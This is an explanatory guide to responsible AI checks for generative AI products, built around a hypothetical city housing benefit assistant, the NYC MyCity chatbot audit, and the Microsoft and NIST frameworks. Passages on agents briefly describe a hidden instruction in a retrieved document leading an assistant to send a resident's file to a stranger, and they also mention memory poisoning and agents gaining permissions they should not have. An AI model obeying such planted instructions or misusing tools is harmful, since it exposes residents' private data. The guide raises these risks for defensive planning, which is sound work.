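# Responsible AI checks for generative AI applications, from prototype to production

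## What changes when a generative AI prototype becomes a product

Responsible AI checks are the tests, reviews and approvals that an organisation requires for an AI product before and during its use. The checks start from principles, the broad values (fairness, safety, privacy, accountability) that companies and public bodies commit to. Nobody can test a principle directly, so organisations write requirements for what a team must do or show before its product can go forward, then check whether the team has met them.

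Software teams have long checked their products before release, but some of the assumptions behind those checks don't hold for generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. A team can build an impressive prototype very quickly and still know little about how it will behave when the public uses it.

### A benefits assistant and its parts

A hypothetical city plans to add an assistant to its website to answer residents' typed questions about housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. The assistant will write its answers from the city's own documents. The city expects 5,000 questions a day.

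What residents will use is an application, and the model is only one of its five parts. The model here is a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The city will not train one. That takes so much data, hardware and expertise that most businesses prefer an existing model, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy and operate generative AI applications*, a guide for developers. The city's team supplies or sets up the rest:

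- The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the model receives before any resident types a word, such as "answer only from the passages supplied".
- Retrieval is a search step that fetches relevant passages from the city's documents.
- Filters check text on its way in and on its way out.
- The interface is the web page, with its text box, its links to sources and its button for reporting a bad answer.

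Suppose a resident asks, "my son moved back in, do I lose money?" An input filter looks for things the resident should not have pasted, such as a bank account number. Retrieval picks out a few passages about adults who live with a claimant. The software joins the system prompt, the passages and the question into one text and sends it to the model, which writes a reply. An output filter checks the reply, and the interface shows it. If retrieval picks the wrong passage, even an excellent model will write a fluent wrong answer, which is why Google Cloud advises developers to evaluate the whole chain as well as each component.

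The British government runs a service of this design called GOV.UK Chat. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes it as a conversational system with retrieval that draws on 80,000 pages of official guidance.

### Stages and gates

A product like the assistant usually passes through six stages. At the idea stage, the city decides what problem it has and whether generative AI suits that problem. AWS's *Generative AI lifecycle*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, also places the measures of success and a first account of the risks at this stage. The second stage is a prototype, a quick version for learning whether the idea can work. The third is a test build, which has all the parts and the real documents, but only staff and testers use it. The fourth is a limited release to a small group of residents, and the fifth is general release to everybody. The last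 stage is operation, which lasts until the product is shut down.

Other organisations divide the same process into different stages. Government teams in Britain and Australia use discovery, alpha, beta and live. In the New South Wales government's version, described in Digital NSW's *Agile approach to service delivery*, teams test ideas with prototypes in alpha, then build and test a working service in beta. A team in beta may go back to discovery if it finds that it needs to work on a different problem.

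Milestones separate the stages, and at each one someone checks the requirements. Some milestones are gates, which the product cannot pass until named checks succeed or an authorised person grants an exception. *Agile Delivery and Lifecycle*, from NHSBSA, which runs business services for the health service in England, describes one such gate. A team invites a limited number of people into a "private beta", improves the service, and must then take an assessment before the "public beta". *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026), from NISTA, the British government's authority for major projects, sets out reviews for each phase of agile development.

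For the benefits assistant, the gate before general release might require a minimum accuracy score, a finished privacy review and the head of housing's signature. If the city wants to release the assistant before the privacy review is finished, someone with the authority to make that decision has to approve it by name. Without a gate, a prototype can end up in public use simply because it works and people like it.

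### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

Suppose the city also has an ordinary benefits calculator. A tester enters a household's rent, income and number of children. The rules allow exactly one correct figure, so the result is either right or wrong. The calculator will show the same figure tomorrow unless someone changes the code or the rates. The team can learn most of what it needs to know from a few hundred such cases, chosen at the edges of the rules.

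The assistant has no single expected output. Dozens of wordings would acceptably answer the question about the son, and many others would mislead, some by leaving out one exception. The same question can also produce different answers, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and the software usually picks one of the likelier words at random.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions from 2023 until early 2026, gave opposite answers to the same question. It once replied, correctly, that landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers. When ten staff members of the news outlet The Markup asked the same question, it told all of them no, according to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. A single demonstration could therefore have shown the correct answer and missed the error.

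Suppose the team demonstrates the assistant with 20 questions, randomly sampled from what residents ask, and it gets all 20 right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. An assistant that passes this demonstration could therefore still get about one answer in seven wrong, or about 700 a day if it receives 5,000 questions a day.

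The builders choose the questions in a demonstration, and unlike residents, they have read the documents and know the official words, so the questions are not a random sample. Google Cloud points out that developers cannot characterise beforehand what inputs a generative AI system will receive, and that even insignificant changes to an input can affect how well the model does its task. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives examples from MyCity. When the auditors asked about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", they got nothing useful, but changing the end to "5 year old kid" produced a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors noted that this could most affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language, many of whom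 will use a housing benefit assistant.

Even good test results become outdated as the application changes. When the city changes its benefit rates or rewrites its guidance, retrieval may find different passages. The auditors thought New York's continual updates to the chatbot's data might explain some of its inconsistency. The model can also change, because the supplier retires an old version or the city moves to a better one. Google Cloud warns that a prompt that works well with one version of a model often works less well with another. GOV.UK Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, a model from Anthropic, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Test scores from before a switch like that don't measure how the application performs afterward.

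The team can still test a generative system, but it needs to use an evaluation, a repeatable test that scores the system's outputs on a set of inputs. The evaluation should include many questions in residents' own words and run each one several times. The team also needs to repeat it whenever part of the system changes.

### From principle to recorded evidence

An evaluation only helps if somebody has decided what it is for. For the benefits assistant, one chain from a principle down to the evidence might run like this:

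- Principle: the city treats its residents fairly.
- Requirement: a resident who writes in misspelt English or in Spanish gets an answer as correct as one who writes in formal English.
- Test: staff put 200 real questions to the assistant in all three forms and compare each answer with one that a benefits officer has approved; at least 95% must agree in each form.
- Recorded evidence: a dated file holds the scores, the failed answers, the versions of the model, system prompt and documents, and the name of the person who accepted the result.

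The requirement is met at a score of 95% or higher. The comparison with an approved answer matters because, if the test only checked whether the three forms produced the same answer, an assistant that gave the same wrong answer to all three would pass.

Each step down the chain also covers less than the one before. Fairness involves far more than spelling and language, so an application could get a full score on this test and still be unfair in other ways, for example to residents without internet access. A principle therefore needs several requirements, and someone has to judge whether together they come close to what the principle meant. The written record lets a person outside the team check any of this a year later.

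### Who controls what

The city cannot carry out every step in the chain alone, because it does not control every part of the assistant. Four parties share control of it, though one organisation may play more than one role.

| Party | In the benefits assistant | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The company that trained the model | Training, the model's built-in refusals, when versions change or retire |
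| Platform | The cloud service that hosts the model | Hosting, standard filters, logs and access |
| Application builder | A contractor or the city's software team | System prompt, retrieval, extra filters, interface, tests |
| Deployer | The city's housing department | The documents, who may use the assistant, the staff behind it, whether it stays open |

The model supplier cannot know that the city changed its rules on lodgers last week, and the builder cannot inspect how the model was trained. This is one reason teams put safeguards (measures that lower a risk) in several layers, and EU law gives separate duties to the "provider" who puts a system on the market and the "deployer" who uses it. The deployer has the clearest power of the four because it can close the service at any time.

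The parties in New York were the city's technology office, its Department of Small Business Services, a contractor called Nuvalence, and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service powered the chatbot. A Microsoft spokesperson at first declined to discuss the company's part in building the chatbot. Days later, the company said it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024, Associated Press).

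### The MyCity chatbot

On 16 October 2023, the New York City Mayor's Office announced a plan for responsible AI and a chatbot for business owners in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). The plan's 37 actions included developing a framework for evaluating AI tools and their risks. The chatbot would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Comptroller's auditors date its launch to September. The city therefore released the chatbot to the public while the framework for evaluating such tools was still only planned.

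The Markup's investigation, published on 29 March 2024, found that the chatbot had said landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, businesses could refuse cash and employers could take their workers' tips. Apart from narrow exceptions, these answers are wrong in New York. When Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot further, it said a landlord could legally lock out a tenant. Offenhartz reported that it also said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

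The city left the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but defended the release: "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Real users do find faults that no test team thinks of, so Adams was partly right. But a business owner who gets a confident wrong answer about tips has no way of recognising the fault, and the person who loses money may be a waiter who never used the chatbot. The city also strengthened its disclaimer to tell users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

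New York City officials called the chatbot a pilot, though anybody with a browser could use it. GOV.UK Chat had something closer to a limited release. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots over 18 months. Its builders added it to the government's app only after those pilots, as Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced in May. In March 2025, a year after the investigation, New York widened its chatbot's remit from business questions to city services in general. Officials later told the Comptroller's auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta testing, which meant it would never have to pass the checks for leaving beta.

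The December 2025 audit shows that the city could produce little evidence of testing its chatbot. The auditors recommended red teaming, or structured attempts to make the chatbot fail, and the technology office replied that it already did this. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. City policy also required performance tests with set criteria before any release, and officials said they had run them. The auditors asked for the results and approvals for the most recent releases but got no proof that those releases had met the criteria. Scans the auditors received later showed that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load, against a standard of three seconds, though the office argued that a looser limit applied.

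The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The technology office reported accuracy above 95% every week, but the auditors found that it had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by questions asked put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. Users gave a thumbs up or down on only 70 of more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of those ratings were thumbs down. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the office preferred to divide complaints by all answers, which gives about 2%. Neither figure reliably measures dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are probably more likely to click and people who don't click aren't necessarily content.

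GOV.UK Chat's builders have claimed 90% accuracy in tests, which is within the range the auditors calculated for MyCity. The two figures probably do not measure the same thing. Even if they did, readers could not tell from a percentage whether the wrong answers concern minor matters, such as opening hours, or serious ones, such as evictions.

The city eventually closed the MyCity chatbot because of money and a change of mayor. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, Adams's successor, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and named it as a way to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press coverage, and that by 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, with a note that its "beta test has ended". The chatbot had been open for more than two years, including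 about 22 months after The Markup published its first findings.

The city council had meanwhile passed a law requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the tools city agencies use and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budget includes $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

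## How AI principles became written requirements

When New York City released its chatbot in 2023, large technology companies had been publishing AI principles for about five years. The principles were short and general, and the companies needed years to work out what product teams had to do to meet them. Microsoft's attempt is the easiest to follow because the company published one version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal document that turns principles into requirements for product teams. The standard has gone through three versions since 2019.

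### The principles of 2018

Under seven principles that Google published in June 2018, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be made available only for uses that fit the other six principles. Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Days earlier the company had confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

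Microsoft adopted six principles in the same year: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the same six as the foundation of its work.

A developer would have struggled to use Google's principles as standards, although Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". On bias, Google promised to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", and admitted that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple and differs between cultures. Someone building the benefits assistant could not learn from this which residents to consider, how large a difference between them would be unjust, or what to do after finding an unjust difference. Because Google promised only to seek to avoid unjust impacts, a team that looked for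 unfairness and failed to remove it would still have kept the promise.

CBS News noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be accountable for following its AI principles. Critics complained more generally that companies judged their own compliance with the AI principles they wrote and faced no penalty for breaking them.

Google's list of refusals came closer to a requirement. If the company had sold a missile guidance system, anyone could have identified the rule it had broken. But Google could still pursue a harmful technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the ban on weapons covered only technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people. It was arguable whether that ban covered software that analyses drone footage.

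### One principle, nine requirements

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Standard in 2019 but concluded it was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft (2022) released the second version publicly in June of that year. According to its introduction, the company rewrote the Standard because laws and norms had not caught up with AI, and product teams needed to know what the company's principles meant for them.

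The 2022 version divides each principle into goals, and each goal into numbered requirements. In a blog post on the release, Microsoft (2022) used accountability as its example of a broad principle that needed breaking down. The Standard sets five goals for accountability. Under one of them, a team must complete an impact assessment, a document about how the system could affect people, organisations and society. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year, when adding an intended use, and before each new release stage. It is easier to check whether a team has produced an approved assessment than whether it has been accountable.

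Fairness has three goals. One concerns systems that allocate resources or opportunities, and another concerns outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people. The remaining goal, which Microsoft numbers F1, is that a system should give a similar quality of service to different demographic groups. Its nine requirements amount to the following work:

- Name the groups that may get worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older people who speak little English.
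- Check whether the data sets cover those groups, and collect data to fill the gaps.
- Decide how to measure quality, on which parts of the system and with what test data.
- Set targets for each measure: any minimum level that every group should reach, and the largest acceptable difference between groups.
- Run the evaluation, and reconsider the design if a group falls short.
- Record any justifiable factors behind the differences that remain, such as background noise in speech recognition.
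- Record the results, decide how often to repeat the evaluation, and tell customers about the remaining differences.

The two targets catch different failures. An assistant that answers 70% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish treats the two groups equally but serves both poorly. One that scores 99% in English and 91% in Spanish would meet a 90% minimum, but Spanish speakers would get wrong answers nine times as often.

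Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to look for unfairness, measure it and disclose it, but left each team to decide how much was acceptable. A team that missed its F1 targets could still release the product if it documented the reasons and informed customers. The rules for human oversight were somewhat stricter, since a team that missed those criteria had to agree on a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap. Microsoft conceded that it is seldom clear how to trade overall performance against differences between groups, and told teams to consult their attorney.

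*Ethical AI 2.0* reports that Microsoft stopped offering new customers a face recognition feature that estimated people's age, gender and emotions, in order to comply with the new version of its requirements. Existing customers could keep the feature until June 2023. New customers also had to apply for access to face recognition and text-to-speech. Microsoft had held the same six principles for years while it sold those estimates, and withdrew them only when it had written requirements to apply. Public criticism of emotion recognition may have contributed, but a visible change to a product is better evidence that the requirements had an effect than the company's descriptions of its own process.

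### A common scheme, and rules for generative AI

Microsoft had written its Standard for its own teams. In January 2023, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which any organisation could use. According to NIST's resource page for the framework, more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. The framework is voluntary and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, doesn't lead to a certificate.

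The framework sorts the work into four functions. For the benefits assistant they might look like this:

- **Govern:** the city decides which rules apply to all its AI products, who may approve one and who answers for it afterwards.
- **Map:** the team works out who will use the assistant and what could go wrong. A resident might lose money by acting on a wrong answer about lodgers, or someone's bank details might end up in a log.
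- **Measure:** the team tests how often these things happen, and how well its safeguards prevent them.
- **Manage:** the team deals with the most serious risks, perhaps by adding a filter or passing some questions to a housing officer. It may accept a small risk, or drop a feature that it can't make safe enough.

In NIST's framework, Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's work on AI, while Map, Measure and Manage apply to a particular system at particular stages. Teams also repeat these three functions. For example, the team has to map and measure again when the city changes its rules on lodgers.

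NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. None of them sets an acceptable level of risk, which depends on the organisation's own tolerance. A city could work through all four functions and still release an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, although it would know that error rate and someone would have accepted it.

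Meanwhile, generative AI had exposed a weakness in Microsoft's 2022 text. If some groups got worse results, F1 required the team to reconsider its training data, its training algorithm and its objective function, the quantity a model is trained to maximize or minimize. A team that builds on another company's language model can't change any of these, and the 2022 fairness requirements barely covered the parts it does control.

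In 2023 Microsoft wrote a separate set of requirements for generative AI and arranged them under NIST's four functions. A team that uses an existing model must review what is known about the model's abilities and limits, then map, measure and manage the risks of its own application. Mapping begins with the impact assessment from the 2022 Standard and adds privacy reviews, security reviews and red teaming. One of Microsoft's measures is groundedness, which is how well an answer agrees with the source material. For the benefits assistant, a groundedness score would catch an invented rule but not an outdated one, since an answer can agree perfectly with last year's rates. To manage risks, teams add content filters, warn users that answers may be inaccurate, and prepare a way to return to an earlier version.

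In July 2024, NIST added its own Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for each. Several clearly apply to the benefits assistant, including confabulation (confident false statements), data privacy, harmful bias and "value chain" risk, which comes from components that other companies supply. The city can leave others, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, mostly to the company that trained the model. The profile therefore works best as a checklist for the mapping stage, when the team has to consider all 12 risks but can set some aside with a short reason.

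### Google and NIST revise their texts

On 4 February 2025 Google noted on its 2018 announcement that it had updated its AI principles. The new version replaced the seven principles with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. Google dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. It now promised human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

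Two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended the new approach in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and some Google employees criticised the change, which removed the part of the 2018 text that outsiders could most easily check. Google had made the pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them without anyone's permission. Microsoft could do the same with anything in its Standard that the law does not also require.

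In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise its framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers released in March 2026, concedes that NIST had published no such version. In summer 2026 NIST's website still described version 1.0 as under revision.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comments on a draft revision of version 1.0, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use instead of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The draft keeps the same four functions, so an organisation that has arranged its checks around them should not have to start again. Version 1.0 remains the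 finished text until NIST completes the new one.

This is a good reason for the city to write its own requirements rather than refer to somebody else's framework. A city requirement on answers in Spanish stays in force until the city changes it, regardless of what NIST's final text contains about bias.

### Why Microsoft rebuilt its Standard in 2026

By 2025 Microsoft's teams had several documents to follow besides the 2022 Standard. The company had added the generative AI requirements in 2023, then guidance on new capabilities such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer. In February 2025 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers highly capable models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a redesigned Standard that accommodates these additions.

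A fixed rulebook had stopped working partly because products no longer had a standard structure. In older machine learning, a team could usually assess one model, its training data and one defined use. An application today may combine several models with outside tools and data. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, may also remember earlier sessions and carry out long sequences of steps. The risks depend on how the builders connected the parts and what they allowed each part to do.

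If the benefits assistant can only read the city's documents and reply, a malicious instruction hidden in one of those documents can at worst cause a bad answer. If the assistant can also access residents' files and email, the same instruction might make it send someone's file to a stranger. A test of the model alone would show no difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

The law had also become less settled. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for the redesign. With a single list of rules for everyone, each new law or capability would either lengthen the list for teams it didn't concern or lead to another separate document.

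The new Standard sorts requirements by Microsoft's role. A Developer Chapter covers the AI technologies Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. A Deployer Chapter, which no earlier version had, covers other companies' applications that Microsoft deploys inside or outside the company. The two roles need different rules because a deployer usually can't redesign the product, only decide how to use it.

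The Developer Chapter then has separate rules for three layers of technology:

| Layer | An example from Microsoft | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model | The language model that writes the answers |
| Platform service | Foundry Agent Service, for building and running agents | The cloud service that hosts the model |
| Application | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work | The assistant that residents use |

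This assigns each duty to a team that can carry it out. Agents do not have their own layer, because models, platform services and applications can all have agentic abilities.

Within each layer there are core requirements and scenario requirements. Every team working at a layer must meet its core requirements. They start with an instruction to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has capabilities or uses that call for further checks. Those findings determine which scenario requirements apply. Microsoft names three scenarios:

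- **Frontier models.** The requirements here lead a team to the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework, so that it does not have to reconcile two sets of rules.
- **Agents.** Microsoft has added methods for finding threats that ordinary software checks may miss, such as an agent that misuses a tool or gains permissions it should not have. Another is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for the agent to remember.
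- **Sensitive interactions.** These rules concern open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must use techniques to stop a system from behaving as if it were human, and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

If the city used this structure, the plain question-and-answer assistant would mostly have to meet the core requirements for applications. A later version that filled in and submitted a form for the resident would also have to meet the requirements for agents. If the city then let it remember residents and chat with them about their worries, the rules on sensitive interactions would apply as well. The city would not have to rewrite the core requirements at any stage.

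Teams at Microsoft submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Teams answer a small set of factual questions, and an automated process sends them the requirements that match. More than 450 further submissions concerned Sensitive Uses, Microsoft's term for high-impact uses that need extra review.

A wrong answer at the start can hide requirements that apply to a product. A team that does not realise its product counts as an agent will never see the rules for agents, but may still meet every requirement it is shown. Under the old single list, the team would have seen those rules. Microsoft has added quality control to the sorting process, which suggests it takes the problem seriously, but such errors are hard to detect from the results because the record of a wrongly sorted product looks complete.

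More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the redesign, and Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly. Some updates come from a programme, launched in 2025, that examines new capabilities before any formal policy covers them. Frequent changes make compliance harder to check later, so an evidence file that says a team "met all requirements" should also give the date and the version of the requirements that the team used.

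### Fairness for the benefits assistant

The city can begin as F1 does, by asking which residents might get worse service, without writing a document on Microsoft's scale. In Microsoft's impact assessment template, a team lists the people affected, identifies groups among them that may need attention, ranks those groups by priority and explains why. The city's staff might list Spanish speakers, people who misspell words or don't know the official terms, people whose households don't fit the patterns the model learned, and people who can't use a website.

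That list leads to three requirements:

1. **Language.** The requirement for equally correct answers in misspelt English and in Spanish belongs here. If Spanish answers turn out worse, the software team can add Spanish documents or translate questions before the retrieval step.
2. **Equal treatment.** Two residents whose circumstances are the same under the benefit rules get the same account of what they can claim. Testers can write pairs of questions that differ only in a name, or in whether a woman lives with a husband or a wife. They must leave income and household size alone, because those ought to change the answer.
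3. **Access.** A resident who can't use the assistant, or gets no useful answer from it, can get the same information from a housing officer by phone or in person within one working day. No change to the software will meet this requirement, so it belongs to the housing department.

A team can act on each of these requirements, and a resident could show that the city had broken one. They also differ in who must do the work and what it costs, which wasn't clear from the word "fairness" alone. The access requirement may well be the most expensive, because the city must keep enough officers to meet it.

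Some people object that a principle loses its meaning when an organisation divides it up like this. Suppose the assistant explains how to appeal against a decision only when a resident asks. It could still meet all three requirements, with correct answers in both languages, the same treatment for similar households, and officers who answer the phone. But people who already know they can appeal would get more help than people who don't, and many would call that unfair. Worse, a team that has met the requirements may stop looking for problems, because it has a document to prove that the assistant is fair. F1 has the same weakness, since it protects only the groups that a team has thought to identify.

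Nobody can check whether a principle is being followed until it is broken into specific requirements. New York had a plan for responsible AI while its chatbot was giving business owners illegal advice. If the city promises only to "treat residents fairly", a manager and a critic can sincerely disagree about whether the assistant does so, with no way to settle the matter. Written requirements also make omissions easier to see. For example, a tenants' group that reads the three requirements above can point out that none of them mentions appeals.

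The reply is convincing for gates, because a reviewer cannot pass or fail a product on a word like "fairness" alone. But the objection is right that no list is complete, so the principle has to stay in use after the list is written. Microsoft's history supports this. The company has kept the same six principles since 2018 while rewriting the requirements twice. If fairness had meant only what the 2019 version contained, there would have been no grounds for calling that version inadequate.

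The 2022 Standard also allowed for problems it did not list. The impact assessment includes a broad question about how a system could affect people, organisations and society, and reviewers have to approve the answer. In the city's case, a reviewer might notice the problem with appeals and refuse approval until the city adds a fourth requirement that the assistant tell residents how to appeal whenever it tells them they may lose money.

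## Before building: intended use, risk level and legal duties

At the first milestone, before they start building, teams write down what the assistant is for and whom it could affect. Without this description, a reviewer can't notice that the assistant might leave out appeals. What teams write also determines how much checking the product gets later and, in the EU, which legal duties apply to it.

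### Describing the product

The team first defines the intended use, meaning who will use the product, for what purpose and in what setting. The city might write that residents will use the assistant on the city's website to find out the housing benefit rules, and that it will answer only from the city's published documents. "An AI assistant for housing benefit" is too vague, since it could mean a tool that explains a rule or one that decides a claim.

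The team also lists excluded uses. The assistant will not tell residents whether they qualify or how much they will get, and housing officers will not use it to decide claims. Listing these exclusions doesn't achieve much by itself, because residents mostly ask about their own situation. The team also has to decide how the assistant should respond to a question like "my son moved back in, do I lose money?" The assistant could explain that another adult in the home can reduce the benefit, link to the form for reporting a change, and give a housing officer's phone number.

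Many of the people affected will never use the assistant. If the resident gets a wrong answer and doesn't report the change, the city may later demand money back, and the landlord may not get the rent. Housing officers will take calls from people the assistant has confused.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the team doesn't intend but can predict. For example, a resident might mistake an explanation for a decision and never apply. Clearer wording and a link to the application form may help. An officer with a backlog might type in a claimant's details and copy the answer into the file. The city can forbid staff to use the assistant for claims and check whether questions are coming from the housing department's network.

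### What an impact assessment contains

The team puts all this into an impact assessment. In Microsoft's template, it fills in one set of answers for each intended use, starting with how the system will solve the problem and who might benefit or suffer from it. The guide that Microsoft wrote for the template also covers fairness, how ready the technology is, how complex the task and its surroundings are, and what role people play. For the benefits assistant, the answers might look like this:

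| Part of the assessment | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Residents wait on the phone to ask questions that the city's documents already answer |
| Benefits and harms | Residents get answers at night and at weekends; a wrong answer may cost someone money or make them miss a deadline |
| Fairness | Spanish speakers and people who misspell words may get worse answers |
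| Readiness | Other organisations use the model widely, but nobody has tried retrieval on the city's documents |
| Role of people | Nobody checks an answer before the resident reads it; officers handle referrals and complaints |
| Surroundings | Anyone can type anything into a public website, and the rules change every year |

The answer in the first row can be a reason to end the project. If most callers are asking when their own claim will be paid, the assistant can't help them because it has no access to claims, and more phone staff might do more good.

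Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency, completed Microsoft's template for GovGPT, a public chatbot. It recorded that the first release would be a public pilot on the agency's own website, and that later releases might have a separate website. It also listed what the next release would support, such as spoken English, separately from what the system might support one day, such as fluent spoken Māori. Recording plans this way gives reviewers advance notice. If the city hopes to add an eligibility check next year, it should say so now, because that feature would change the product's legal category.

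### From a few facts to a risk level

Few organisations have the resources to review every product fully, so they first sort products by risk, a step often called triage. At Microsoft, teams answer factual questions that determine which requirements apply to them. Answering these questions also lets people who aren't experts in responsible AI work out a first risk profile for their product.

It matters that the questions are factual. Anyone can check the answer to "can the system send email?" against its permissions, but two sensible people may disagree about whether the system is "risky". The city could manage with five questions:

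1. Does the output affect whether someone gets money, housing or a public service?
2. Can members of the public use the system?
3. Does it handle personal data?
4. Can it take actions as well as reply?
5. Does its output take effect before a person has checked it?

A "yes" to question 1 or 4 might make the product high risk, and a "yes" to any other question might make it medium risk. A low-risk product, such as a tool that helps staff reword internal newsletters, would need only a short form and the usual security checks. A medium-risk product would need a full impact assessment, an evaluation and a reviewer from outside the team. A high-risk product would also need legal advice and approval from a senior official.

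At Microsoft, a product also needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in a factory.
- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

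Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how such a review can work. An employee submits the case, and a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who advises on these matters, gathers the facts and looks for earlier decisions on similar products. If there are none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a specialist group. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can take actions. Microsoft also has a category of Restricted Uses, for which it can't deploy other firms' applications.

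The benefits assistant could meet the first of the three criteria even though it makes no decisions, because misuse also counts. A resident who mistakes an explanation for a refusal and never applies loses the same money as one the city wrongly refuses.

### When teams classify their own products

Triage relies on the people who build a product to describe it accurately, and they usually want to launch it. A higher risk level may delay them by weeks, so they may make the product sound less risky than it is. Honest mistakes are probably just as important. For example, a team could correctly write "It only explains the rules" on the form in March, but that answer would be wrong by June if a developer had since added a feature that estimates payments.

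Microsoft's 2026 report gives no details of the quality control the company has added to its triage and no figures on how often teams misclassify products, so it is hard to judge whether the controls work. As a simpler safeguard, the company's 2022 Standard required teams to compare their systems with the definitions of Sensitive and Restricted Uses at least once a year. A year is a long time for a product that changes every month, so the city should also repeat the triage whenever the assistant gets a new feature, new data or a new group of users.

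Random checks can also help, but they work better for measuring the problem than for fixing it. Suppose teams at a large company classify 1,000 products as low risk, and 30 of those classifications are wrong. If a central office rechecks 60 of the products at random, it has about an 84% chance of finding at least one error, but on average it will find only about two of the 30.

To find more of them, the office can compare the form with material the team produced for other purposes. A list of the system's permissions shows whether it can send email. The web page shows what the city is inviting residents to do. If the form describes a tool that explains rules but the button on the page reads "Check if you qualify", someone needs to correct either the form or the button.

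### The EU AI Act as amended in 2026

If the city is in the EU, some of its duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosure for many others. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

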